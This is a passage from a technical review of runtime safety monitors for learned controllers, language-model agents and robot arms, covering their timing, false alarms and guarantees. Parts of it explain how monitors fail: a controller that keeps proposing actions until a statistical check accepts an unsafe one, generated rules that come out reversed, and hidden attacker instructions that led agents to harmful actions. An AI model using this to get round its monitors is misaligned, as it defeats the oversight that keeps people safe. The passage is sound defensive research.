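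The shorter time allowance also caused the monitor on the real car to miss more deadlines, 0.5 to 1.7% with 10 ms compared with at most 0.07% with 25 ms. With the longer allowance, the average check took 9 to 11 ms. In the worst setting, the slowest check of each run averaged 31.6 ms with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms, so single checks may have overrun the whole 50 ms period. The program ran on ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee when a task will finish. The learned controllers ran on a separate computer because the camera network used too much of the Jetson's capacity. The timings therefore do not show that the camera network and the monitor would fit on one small computer.

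### When the answer is late

A pass that stops after six of its ten boxes has checked only the first 0.6 s, so the Vanderbilt program finishes any pass it has started, even if it overruns. If no pass has shown that the new command is safe by the deadline, the command must be treated as unsafe, because sending it anyway would disable the monitor whenever the computer was busy.

The system then needs a command that it has already checked. It can switch to the fallback, or repeat the previous command if the last check cleared it for a full second. It can repeat the command only briefly, because each late answer uses another 50 ms of that second and the fallback still needs time to act. *xTRUCE* (2026), a design for settling conflicts between control programs in mobile networks, also requires a verified action to be ready in every decision period, even if the full calculation has not finished.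 It never waits for a language model's reply on services that cannot tolerate delay.

### Whether the fallback can still recover

A clear result means that the current command will not cause a collision for one second, but not that the fallback could prevent one afterwards. If another car swerves across the track, the car may enter what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, in which every available manoeuvre ends in a crash. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their cars can enter such states. They did not verify the fallback, so the proof covers only the computation of reachable states. The highway formula avoids this gap for a single lane because its proof includes the braking that follows.

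The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable, since a safe state may already be unrecoverable. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies this rule to learned controllers that balance load between mobile-network cells. The monitor does not switch while the state is in the trigger set, so that set may contain only states from which the fallback can still restore normal load without an overload.

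A calculation for one cell shows how delay affects the trigger set. Let x be the cell's deviation from its target load, with overload at x = 1. In one of Al-Eryani's test networks, an uncorrected deviation can grow by a factor of 1.48 per step. Suppose, for illustration, that the fallback can remove 0.3 per step. From x = 0.6, the next value is 1.48 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.588, so the load recovers. From x = 0.7, the next value is 0.736, and the deviation keeps growing until the cell overloads. The load recovers only if x is below 0.3/0.48 = 0.625 when the fallback starts.

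Suppose the learned controller can raise x by up to 0.1 per step until the fallback takes over. The alarm threshold must be low enough that x is at most 0.625 at the handover.

| Steps of delay | Highest workable threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.354 |
| 2 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.048 |
| 4 | none |

With four steps of delay, the fallback can be too late even if the load was exactly on target at the last reading. The delay includes the time needed to estimate the state. Al-Eryani's monitor reconstructs the state from a window of readings, and with a window of four, its estimate is of the state three steps earlier. One more step for computing and switching would bring the delay to four steps and leave no workable threshold in this example. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces the delay the system can tolerate.

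Returning control to the learned controller also takes time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an experiment in which a wheeled robot switched between a learned path tracker and a high-assurance tracker. The combined controller kept the robot within 0.9 m of its path, as planned, but the rule for switching back required the robot to stay in high-assurance mode for 12.45 s, and its average speed fell.

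### Replacing the learned controller

The reachability check uses the proposed command and the motion model but no information about the network, so engineers should be able to retrain the network without repeating the safety argument. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is justified. They call an action viable if it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback able to take over.

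A common type of monitor applies a statistical test to each proposed action and wrongly accepts a nonviable one at most 5% of the time. Some controllers respond to a rejection by proposing another action. If every proposal is nonviable and the test's errors are independent, the chance that the test accepts at least one within k attempts can be as high as 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The test therefore gives much less protection against a controller that keeps trying, even if nobody designed that controller to defeat the monitor.

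Wan and colleagues' remedy is to compute the whole set of permitted actions without relying on the controller's proposals. The monitor must then limit the probability that this set contains even one nonviable action. They prove that this is both necessary and sufficient for a limit on executing nonviable proposals that holds for every controller. To extend the guarantee to the safety of the whole system, the controller must have no other way to reach the motors, and engineers must certify the fallback separately. The probability of a violation is then at most

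Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the monitor's estimated range, εₜ is the probability that the set of permitted actions is wrong for that range at step t, and η is the risk left over from the design-time proof. Calculating the permitted set exactly makes every εₜ zero, but otherwise even small errors add up. At 20 decisions a second, an εₜ of 0.01% adds 12 percentage points to the bound in one minute.

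The estimated range must also be valid for every controller. Calibrating a conformal margin on runs of one controller does not ensure this by itself, because a new controller may take the system into states that were rare or absent in those runs.

The racing cars meet only some of these requirements. Their check does not depend on the network, but it does not establish that an action is viable, and the fallback has no certificate. The collision counts are consistent with these gaps. With the same monitor and fallback, the path follower had no collisions and the camera network had 12, so safety still depended on the controller, which a generator-independent guarantee is meant to prevent.

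Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies when the monitor cannot observe the full state. Suppose an action is viable in one state but not in another, and the two states produce nearly the same observations. Let α be the permitted risk that the set of accepted actions includes a nonviable one in the second state, β the chance that the monitor rejects the action in the first state, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how different the observations are. Then α + β + δ must be at least 1. With α = 5% and δ = 20%, the monitor must reject the action at least 75% of the time in the first state, where it is viable. Engineers can avoid this problem if a design-time proof rules out the second state, or if some other action is viable in both.

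### How many controllers one loop can host

Mobile networks raise a further problem, because many control programs can act on the same equipment. O-RAN, an open architecture for the radio part of these networks, has a control loop for decisions that take between about 10 ms and 1 s. *SoK: Semantic Decision Engines in Network Control Loops* (2026) explains that collecting data, communicating and carrying out the decision all share that time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that monitoring gets only the time that remains.

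A monitor that looks for conflicts between every pair of N controllers has N(N − 1)/2 pairs to check. If each check took 0.1 ms and 20 ms were available, it could handle 20 controllers, which form 190 pairs. Doubling the time to 40 ms would raise the limit only to 28, and if slower data collection cut the time to 10 ms, the limit would fall to 14. These figures are illustrative, and *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* leaves measuring how long the checks really take to future experiments. Al-Eryani and U. Baroudi are preparing a companion paper on the longest delay such a loop can tolerate and the number of applications it can host.

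A monitor's computation can be a minor part of the delay. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), an arbiter decides between AI agents that control a radio network. Delivering a decision to the base station took a median of 264.7 ms over 750 measurements. The agents acted every 5 s, and observing the result took about another second. The researchers estimated the total delay at about 7 s and made the arbiter wait 8 s between switches. The arbiter's computing time was negligible by comparison, so a faster arbiter would hardly have shortened the wait.

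## Language-model agents with reactive and predictive rule enforcement

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one at a time, such as running code, sending an email or moving a robot's arm. The racing cars' monitor computed reachable states from equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for a language model's next choice. Monitoring is easier in other ways, because the agent takes seconds to choose an action, and each action is a named command that a program can inspect before it runs.

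Overlapping teams at Singapore Management University have built two monitors that act at different times. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) checks events such as a proposed action against written rules. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, estimates the risk of a later violation and intervenes while the current action is still harmless.

### A rule for pouring water

An AgentSpec rule has three parts. The trigger is a proposed action, a change in the surroundings or the end of the task. The check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement stops the agent, consults the user, carries out a prescribed action or prompts the language model to reconsider.

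Suppose a user tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent plans five actions: find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop, pour. One rule covers this case:

- Trigger: pour
- Check: the target is not on a list of objects that may get wet
- Enforcement: stop

The first four actions do not trigger the rule. Before the fifth, the monitor looks for "laptop" on the list, does not find it, and stops the robot with the mug still full. A houseplant is on the list, so the robot may water it. An incomplete list causes false alarms rather than missed hazards, because any object missing from it counts as unsafe. This rule alone prevented 96 of the benchmark's dangerous tasks.

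For agents that write code, the rule conditions examine the program text. One rule requires user approval if a program both contacts a website outside an approved list and prints something. It doesn't check whether the printed text came from that website, so it can also stop a harmless program.

### How well the written rules work

Wang and colleagues tested 25 hand-written rules on 750 risky coding instructions. Their category results add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. They flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

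In the household tests, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without monitoring, and none with the rules. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The researchers had written AgentSpec's rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules separately on recorded runs and got much worse results. On code, the rules caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but raised 31 false alarms. On household tasks, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. The household tasks came from the same benchmark, but the new labels also counted behaviour such as carrying liquids near electronics as unsafe, which a rule triggered by pouring does not cover.

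AutoSpec repairs rules by learning from labelled runs. In one example, a rule flags every network call, including calls from nine harmless scripts that install software packages. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds an unsafe script that reaches the network in a way the rule does not recognise, and adds a second rule for runs that read credentials and contact an outside host. The repaired rules for household tasks missed 3 of 52 unsafe runs and raised 4 false alarms. Those 52 are all the unsafe household runs in the data set, so the score includes runs that AutoSpec learned from.

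### A three-state chain

ProbGuard is meant for dangers that build up over several steps. In one example, a robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor reduces each detailed state to a few yes-or-no answers: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. It leaves out impossible combinations of answers.

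Recorded runs then supply a Markov chain, as in the landing monitor, but here the monitor observes the state directly. If nᵢ is the number of recorded moves from state i, nᵢⱼ the number that led to state j, and kᵢ the number of states that can follow i, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero merely because it never occurred in the recorded runs.

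In the following example, with invented counts, the stove stays on throughout:

| From | To kitchen | To away | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (98 moves) | 79 moves, 0.80 | 19 moves, 0.20 | impossible |
| Away under ten minutes (47 moves) | 34 moves, 0.70 | 9 moves, 0.20 | 4 moves, 0.10 |

Let K and A be the probabilities of reaching the unsafe state within a given number of steps from the kitchen and from the away state. Both are 0 for zero steps, and each further step gives

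K(new) = 0.8K + 0.2A

A(new) = 0.7K + 0.2A + 0.1.

| Steps ahead | Risk from kitchen | Risk from away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 3 | 4% | 13.8% |

The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9 and a horizon of three steps, it does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen, where the probability is 96%, and intervenes as soon as the robot leaves and the probability drops to 86.2%. With θ = 0.85, it would never intervene before the violation. No threshold lets the robot leave for one minute but calls it back after nine, because the chain represents both situations as the same state. Tracking an additional fact, such as whether the robot has been away for five minutes, would separate them, but each extra state requires more data.

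The risk also depends on how much of the future run it covers. Over an unlimited run, the risk in this chain is 100% from either state, because the cooking never ends. ProbGuard's standard query covers the whole future run, so its chain needs a safe end state, such as the stove being switched off.

An engineer could also handle the stove with a reactive rule that sends the robot back after eight minutes. Prediction is more useful when nobody knows in advance which situations tend to lead to danger.

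### What the early warning costs

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a household agent run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They estimated each chain from 30 recorded runs per task. An alarm either stopped the agent or added the rule, the current state and the predicted risk to its prompt as a warning.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
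| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe runs, but the agent completed less than a fifth as many tasks as before. Warning the model preserved most of the completed tasks but left more runs unsafe, since the model can continue despite the warning.

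The warning times come from a separate test on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning, depending on the scenario. The shortest warning is too short for a driver or a fallback controller to act on. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

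The method has a statistical guarantee that the learned chain's safety probability is close to the true one. For the household tasks, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs to keep the error to at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The tests used 30 runs, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The guarantee also holds only if the chosen questions capture everything that affects the next step.

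The paper gives no side-by-side safety figures for ProbGuard and AgentSpec. In separate household tests, AgentSpec reduced task completion far less than ProbGuard, but its safe and dangerous tasks were measured separately, and its rules covered hazards that were already known.

### Predicting data leaks

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies Markov prediction to office and programming tasks. Reading a confidential file and sending an email are both often part of the job, but sending an email after reading the file can leak data. Its state therefore records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules map the 60 possible combinations to five risk levels, and *SafetyDrift* estimates a separate Markov chain over those levels for each type of task.

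In 72 test runs with Claude Sonnet, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

Task type alone may explain the monitor's result. Across all 357 recorded runs, violations occurred in every communication task, 80% of data-handling tasks, and about 4% of the others. If the test set had the same mix, an alarm on every communication and data-handling task would catch 36 of the 38 violations and cause false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. These are exactly the monitor's scores, and such an alarm would not need to observe the agent. The labels also depend mainly on which tools the agent used, so an email full of customer records gets the same label as one with the personal details removed.

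*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses sampling to estimate the probability that a bad pattern will occur in the next k steps. This avoids the need to design a set of states by hand, but if the samples come from a language model, each prediction requires additional model calls.

### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules from descriptions of the risks and a few examples. The rules stopped 87% of risky programs and prevented 5 of 8 traffic violations. For the household agent, the paper gives 95.56% as both the precision and the share of dangerous cases stopped, but it gives the recall as 70.96%. Recall is the share of dangerous cases stopped, so the true share is unclear.

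The mistakes are easier to interpret. One generated rule banned all pouring, even for watering plants. Another protected only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones.

Studies find that translating natural language into temporal logic often produces well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the generated formulas were well formed but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning, and the older general-purpose models in the comparison did worse. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models did much better, translating most requirements well, but they often reversed the direction of one if-then statement. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas become larger and more deeply nested. *Efficient Natural Language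 to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that only large cloud models reach usable accuracy without extra training.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the failures that occur when a program enforces generated rules exactly as written. Their compiler uses a 26-billion-parameter model to turn a customer-service policy into rules about which tools an agent may use and when. In one case, the policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The generated rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could proceed.

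The compiler finds such faults without a theorem prover. It compares the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy the rule's condition, and checks that each blocked tool has the arguments the condition needs. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. In a separate experiment without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

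With the checked rules, the share of state-changing actions that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline's starting figure is high partly because one clause is read strictly, so that the customer must confirm each change separately. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the figure is 36.8%. The agent completed at least as many airline tasks as before, and the change in completed shop tasks was not significant.

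Stricter rules can greatly reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks. On a set of office-messaging tasks, the compiler replaced a condition that could never trigger with a broader one. Hidden instructions from an attacker then led to a harmful action in none of 105 runs, down from 15, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### A correct check of the wrong rule

Suppose a policy allows transfers over $1,000 only if the user has confirmed them. A reversed translation allows confirmed transfers only if they exceed $1,000. A monitor with the reversed rule accepts an unconfirmed transfer of $5,000 and blocks a confirmed transfer of $20. As with CopilotVerifier, a proof that the monitor implements its formula would not reveal the mistake.

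Yu and colleagues found a real case of this kind. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler instead produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, and the rule passed every structural check. They discovered the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

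A generated rule can also match a human-written one and still be wrong about the policy. The airline prohibited flight changes on basic-economy bookings but allowed cabin upgrades. The generated rule and the hand-written rule that the researchers used for scoring both blocked upgrades as well as flight changes. The scoring therefore counted permitted upgrades as violations that the monitor had correctly prevented.

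Formal checks can still find rules that contradict each other or can never be satisfied. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds a coverage check, which looks for at least one formal rule for each relevant requirement in the text, because enforcement cannot restore a condition that the translation omitted. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists provably correct translation as an open problem.

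Some systems also enforce rules about the order of actions. *VIGIL* (2026) checks each decision against the whole recorded run with one query to an SMT solver and identifies the action that broke the rule. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same as hand-written ones, with no violations and 42% of tasks completed. That test used ordinary retail requests, so it provides little evidence about whether both sets of rules would stop the same harmful requests.

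### Milliseconds for a rule, seconds for a model

A symbolic check evaluates a few conditions or looks up a stored probability, while a model-based check sends the proposed action, and often the conversation, to another language model. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) measured a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and a guard model that also explains its verdict, alongside a GPT-5.5 agent that took 3.75 seconds per step. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines rules with a model judge, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a model to verify each action that would change something.

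| Type of check | Source | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled rule | Yu and colleagues | 0.003 ms |
| AgentSpec rule | Wang and colleagues | 1.1 to 2.8 ms |
| Markov chain, stored results | Wang and Wei | 5 to 50 ms |
| Markov chain, computed each time | Wang and Wei | 430 ms |
| Classifier without explanation | *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s |
| Model judge | *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s |
| Guard model with explanation | *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s |
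| Model verifier | *PolicyGuard* | 7.9 s, or 2.6 s with a smaller model |

These figures are averages or medians from different computers, and the last row includes the time the action itself takes, but the differences are still large enough to matter. At 3.75 seconds per step, an agent would take 75 seconds to complete a 20-step task. AgentSpec's rules would add at most 0.06 seconds, the classifier 3 seconds, and the guard model 31 seconds.

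The slower check does not always give better results. Yu and colleagues built their own version of a model verifier and compared it with their compiled rules on the airline tasks. Task success did not differ significantly, but the average run took 37.1 seconds with the verifier and 21.3 seconds with the rules. When they replaced the verifier's model with one that ran locally, the verifier did significantly worse than the rules.

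*Agent-Sentry* uses a model to judge only the cases that the rules do not settle, which were 3.1% of decisions. This reduced the average delay from 2.4 seconds to 0.073 seconds per run.

The time per check also excludes the delay after an alarm. If AgentSpec prompts the model to reconsider, the delay includes another model call, and if it asks the user, the delay lasts until the user replies. In the airline tests, runs with compiled rules took 1.2 seconds longer on average than runs without them. The checks took microseconds, so most of that difference probably came from the agent finding another way to proceed after a refusal.

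## A robot arm monitored on a small computer

A robot arm's monitor has only sensor readings, each of which may be slightly wrong, whereas a monitor for a language-model agent can read each command exactly as the agent wrote it. RLola, which extends the RTLola language from the German drone flights, accounts for these errors by computing every value that the readings allow. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* to check whether a simulated arm stayed out of a forbidden region. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and had to keep simplifying its set of possible states to fit a fixed size. Depending on the simplification method, it raised false alarms at about 2% of safe readings or at 30% or more.

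### From one reading to a set of states

Suppose the arm's hand must stay within 50 cm of its base, and a sensor accurate to within 2 cm measures 49 cm. The true distance could be anything from 47 to 51 cm, so the monitor cannot rule out a violation. If it treated the reading as exact, it would raise no alarm even if the hand were at 51 cm.

Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, follow an international standard, ISO 5725, and divide the error into two parts. The reading at time t is

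m(t) = τ(t) + Δ + ε(t),

where τ(t) is the true value, Δ is a calibration error that stays the same for the whole run, and ε(t) is a random error that differs from reading to reading. Engineers have to supply a limit for each part.

The simplest way to represent an uncertain value is to store its lowest and highest possible values, but this doesn't record which values share an error. If x lies between 2 and 6, subtracting the interval from itself gives a range from −4 to 4, even though x − x is always 0. RLola instead represents x as 4 + 2e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1, so the subtraction gives exactly 0. This helps, for example, when a robot moves forward and then back by the same distance, because the calibration error affects both measurements equally and cancels out.

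### Drawing a zonotope

When a monitor tracks several values at once, these expressions together describe a shape called a zonotope. It has a centre c and a list of generators g₁ to gₖ, which are arrows that show how far each error can shift the values. The zonotope contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₖgₖ,

with each β between −1 and 1.

Suppose a monitor calculates the position of a robot's hand above a table, in centimetres, by adding up measured movements. The first movement is along the x axis, and its length is uncertain by up to 1 cm, which gives the generator (1, 0). The second is diagonal, and its error can shift both coordinates together by up to 1 cm, which gives (1, 1). If the measurements put the hand at (4, 3), the set of possible positions is a parallelogram with corners at (2, 2), (4, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 4).

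The hand then moves 2 cm along the y axis, again with an uncertainty of 1 cm. The centre shifts to (4, 5), the new error adds the generator (0, 1), and the parallelogram becomes a hexagon. Each further movement adds another generator, because its random error is independent of the earlier ones. At ten movements a second, the monitor would have 36,000 generators after an hour, and each check would take longer than the last.

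Parallel generators are an exception because the monitor can merge them without changing the set. If a second movement along the x axis adds another (1, 0), the monitor can replace the pair with (2, 0). Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that runs on rails in only eight directions, so a fixed number of generators represents its position exactly. A robot that can move in any direction keeps producing generators that are not parallel, so its monitor has to approximate the set.

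### Two ways to shrink the set

A reduction replaces the zonotope with one that has fewer generators and contains the original. Boxing replaces some generators with the smallest axis-aligned box that covers them. Absorption removes some generators and lengthens others to make up for them.

Suppose the monitor can keep only two generators for the hexagon. Replacing all three with a box gives (2, 0) and (0, 2). Alternatively, the monitor can absorb (0, 1) into the other two. Since (0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0), adding one extra length of each remaining generator covers it, so both double, to (2, 0) and (2, 2).

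| Set | Range of x | Range of y | Range of x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hexagon | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 | −3 to 1 |
| After boxing | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 | −5 to 3 |
| After absorption | 0 to 8 | 3 to 7 | −3 to 1 |

If the forbidden region begins at x = 7, absorption causes a false alarm and boxing does not. Boxing is worse if the region has a diagonal edge, because the monitor then has to check x − y. Which reduction is better depends on what the monitor computes next. Any excess that a reduction adds remains in the set for later steps.

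*Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) attributes the looseness of boxing to its fixed axes. Its method, based on principal component analysis (PCA), rotates the axes to fit the discarded generators before drawing the box.

### Why a larger set misses no alarms

As with the racing cars' boxes, a set that is too large can cause false alarms but not missed ones, because it still contains the true state. This holds as long as sensor errors stay within their limits and the monitor raises an alarm whenever any part of the reduced set lies in the forbidden region.

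RLola lets engineers use a less sensitive rule. If a value ranges from l to u and must stay below v, the alarm goes off when

(u − v)/(u − l) > p,

which means that more than a chosen share p of the range lies above the limit. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, prove how reduction affects this rule, provided that it leaves the centre in place and so widens the range equally on both sides. If p is at most 50%, every alarm that the exact set would cause also occurs with the reduced set. If p is above 50%, reduction adds no false alarms but can suppress correct ones. Suppose the exact range is 3 to 5 and the limit is 3.5, so that 75% of the range is above the limit. If reduction widens the range to 2 to 6, the share falls to 62.5%, and a monitor with p = 65% no longer raises the alarm.

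The theorem compares the reduced set with the exact set, and a monitor that uses the exact set can also miss a violation. With p = 1%, the monitor raises no alarm when only 0.5% of the range is above the limit, although the robot may be in that part. To rule out missed alarms, engineers have to set p to zero and accept more false alarms.

A tolerant rule can also miss contradictions between readings. Suppose a position must stay between 1 and 5, the calibration error is at most 0.9, the random error is at most 0.1, and p is 65%. Readings of 5.2 and, later, 0.8 each leave 60% of the possible range outside the limits, so neither raises an alarm. But the first position is safe only if the calibration error makes the sensor read at least 0.1 too high, and the second only if it makes the sensor read at least 0.1 too low. The calibration error is constant, so at least one position was unsafe. In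 their paper on measurement noise, Finkbeiner and colleagues detect such cases after the run by giving the whole trace to an SMT solver. To do this during operation, the monitor would have to store all its past equations, so they accept that it misses these cases in order to keep its memory constant.

The guarantee also depends on using only reductions that contain the original set. *Zonotents* (2026) includes a probabilistic reduction whose result neither contains the original set nor lies within it. This reduction takes only 1 to 2 ms and may suit a statistical guarantee, but a monitor that used it could miss a violation.

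### Searching for the best sequence of reductions

Engineers usually choose one reduction method and keep it for the whole run. Krsmanović and colleagues let the monitor choose again whenever the zonotope exceeds its size bound. It has four methods to choose from: absorption, two versions of ordinary boxing, and boxing along rotated axes. The search has four steps:

1. Predict the next four readings by extending the recent ones in a straight line.
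2. Try each reduction on the current zonotope, continue the monitor's calculations with the predicted readings, and try each reduction again at every later step.
3. Compare the width of the final set along each axis with that of a copy that was never reduced, and add up the squared differences.
4. Apply the first reduction from the sequence with the smallest total, then repeat the search at the next reading.

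Choosing one of four methods at each of five steps gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. To save time, the search keeps only the four most promising partial sequences after each step, which cuts the number of trial reductions from 1,364 to 68.

The researchers call this method predictive because it forecasts how wide the monitor's set of possible positions will become. It does not predict whether the arm will enter the forbidden region. The arm's monitor is therefore reactive, unlike the landing aircraft's, and engineers have to allow for the arm's stopping distance when they define the forbidden region. A wrong forecast may lead to a poor choice of reduction and so to more false alarms, but the reduced set still contains the exact set.

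### A neural network inside the monitor

To save more time, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the search. The network takes 15 properties of the current zonotope and scores each of the four reductions. It has two layers of 32 neurons and about 1,700 parameters in total. They trained it on 128 simulated runs, using a version of the search that could read the next recorded measurements instead of predicting them.

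The network learned to rank the reductions by comparing them in pairs. Training it to copy the search's first choice would have given it less information, because that choice was absorption about 85% of the time. A network that always chose absorption would have matched most of the search's choices, but absorption alone gave false alarms on almost 40% of safe readings.

The monitor now has its own learning-enabled component, but the safety argument holds without any assumption about it. The network can choose only among reductions that contain the original set, so no choice it makes can cause a missed alarm. Wan and colleagues similarly require the monitor of a learned controller to determine the permitted actions independently of the controller's proposals.

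The network made some poor choices in states unlike those in its training data. The researchers therefore trained three networks, each with extra examples from states that the networks' own choices had led to, and combined their choices by vote. In another version, a short search decides whenever the three networks disagree. The networks agreed on 94% of 69,120 choices, and the search changed the result in 2.65% of all cases.

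### What switching achieved

The simulated arm had five joints and delivered readings ten times a second. Its sensor errors included rounding, jitter, displaced magnets and imperfect calibration. The researchers generated 20 random movements and tested size bounds from 40 to 500. In total, they carried out 1,400 monitoring runs with about 700,000 readings, or roughly 50 seconds per run. These are the results for a size bound of 150:

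| How the monitor chose its reduction | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Always boxing, Combastel's version | 29.68% |
| Always boxing, Girard's version | 32.60% |
| Always absorption | 39.70% |
| Always boxing along rotated axes | 62.11% |
| Best choice for the current step only | 1.96% |
| Search over five steps, predicted readings | 1.78% |
| Search over five steps, recorded readings | 1.76% |
| One network | 5.08% |
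| Three networks voting | 1.92% |
| Three networks, search if they disagree | 1.79% |

A false alarm in this table is one the same monitor would not have raised with an unlimited number of generators. The percentages therefore leave out unnecessary alarms caused by sensor error, which no reduction can prevent. The researchers found no missed alarms with the same comparison. The theorem already implies this result, so it is mainly a check on the program.

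Nearly all the improvement came from switching between methods. Choosing the best reduction for the current step cut the false-alarm rate from 29.68%, with the best fixed method, to 1.96%. Looking four readings further ahead lowered it only to 1.78%. This small advantage was fairly consistent, with the longer search doing better in 107 of 140 combinations of movement and size bound. In a minute of safe movement, with 600 readings, the best fixed method would raise about 178 false alarms, one-step switching about 12, and the longer search about 11. Even 11 would be too many if each one stopped the arm, although several may come from a single approach to the forbidden region.

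The fixed methods did much better in an easier test. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner and colleagues monitored a robot moving freely on a factory floor. Six fixed methods had false-alarm rates between 2.5% and 6.6%, which left far less for switching to improve.

Like reduction, "if" statements can add excess, because RLola has to allow for both outcomes when an uncertain value decides which branch applies. The same paper includes a 142-line specification that checks whether a drive meets the legal conditions for a car emissions test. At some noise levels the monitor could not confirm that the drive was valid, and the researchers suspect these branches were the main cause.

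### Delays on the Raspberry Pi

Krsmanović and colleagues measured the time needed to choose and apply a reduction on one isolated processor core, and compared the 99th percentile with the 100 ms between readings. The search could keep up with the readings only at the low end of the size bounds. The networks added negligible time, so most of the delay came from the reductions they chose. The version with three networks and an occasional search was nearly as fast as a fixed method.

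These figures are 99th percentiles and do not limit how long the slowest 1% of checks can take, so they do not show that the monitor will meet every deadline. For the version that occasionally runs a search, the worst case also includes the time for that search. The measurements exclude the time needed to read the sensors, evaluate the rest of the specification and stop the arm.

Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux*, show how far the longest delay can exceed the 99th percentile on the same model of computer. They ran a drone's control task 250 times a second on an isolated core while other programs kept the processor and memory busy, and measured how late the operating system started the task. With standard Linux and the highest real-time priority, the 99th percentile was 156 microseconds, but the maximum in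 10,000 starts was 1,848 microseconds, about 12 times as long. With a real-time version of Linux, the figures were 130 and 224 microseconds.

Delays of this size would hardly matter to a monitor with 100 ms per reading. However, the longest observed delay is not a proven maximum, and Giacomossi and colleagues attribute the remaining variation mainly to programs competing for memory. Isolating a core does not prevent this, because the cores share memory. Processing camera images on the same computer could therefore slow the monitor down. As a precaution, the monitor could switch to plain boxing whenever time runs short, since it is fast and equally safe, though it would cause more false alarms.

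### A formula instead of a search

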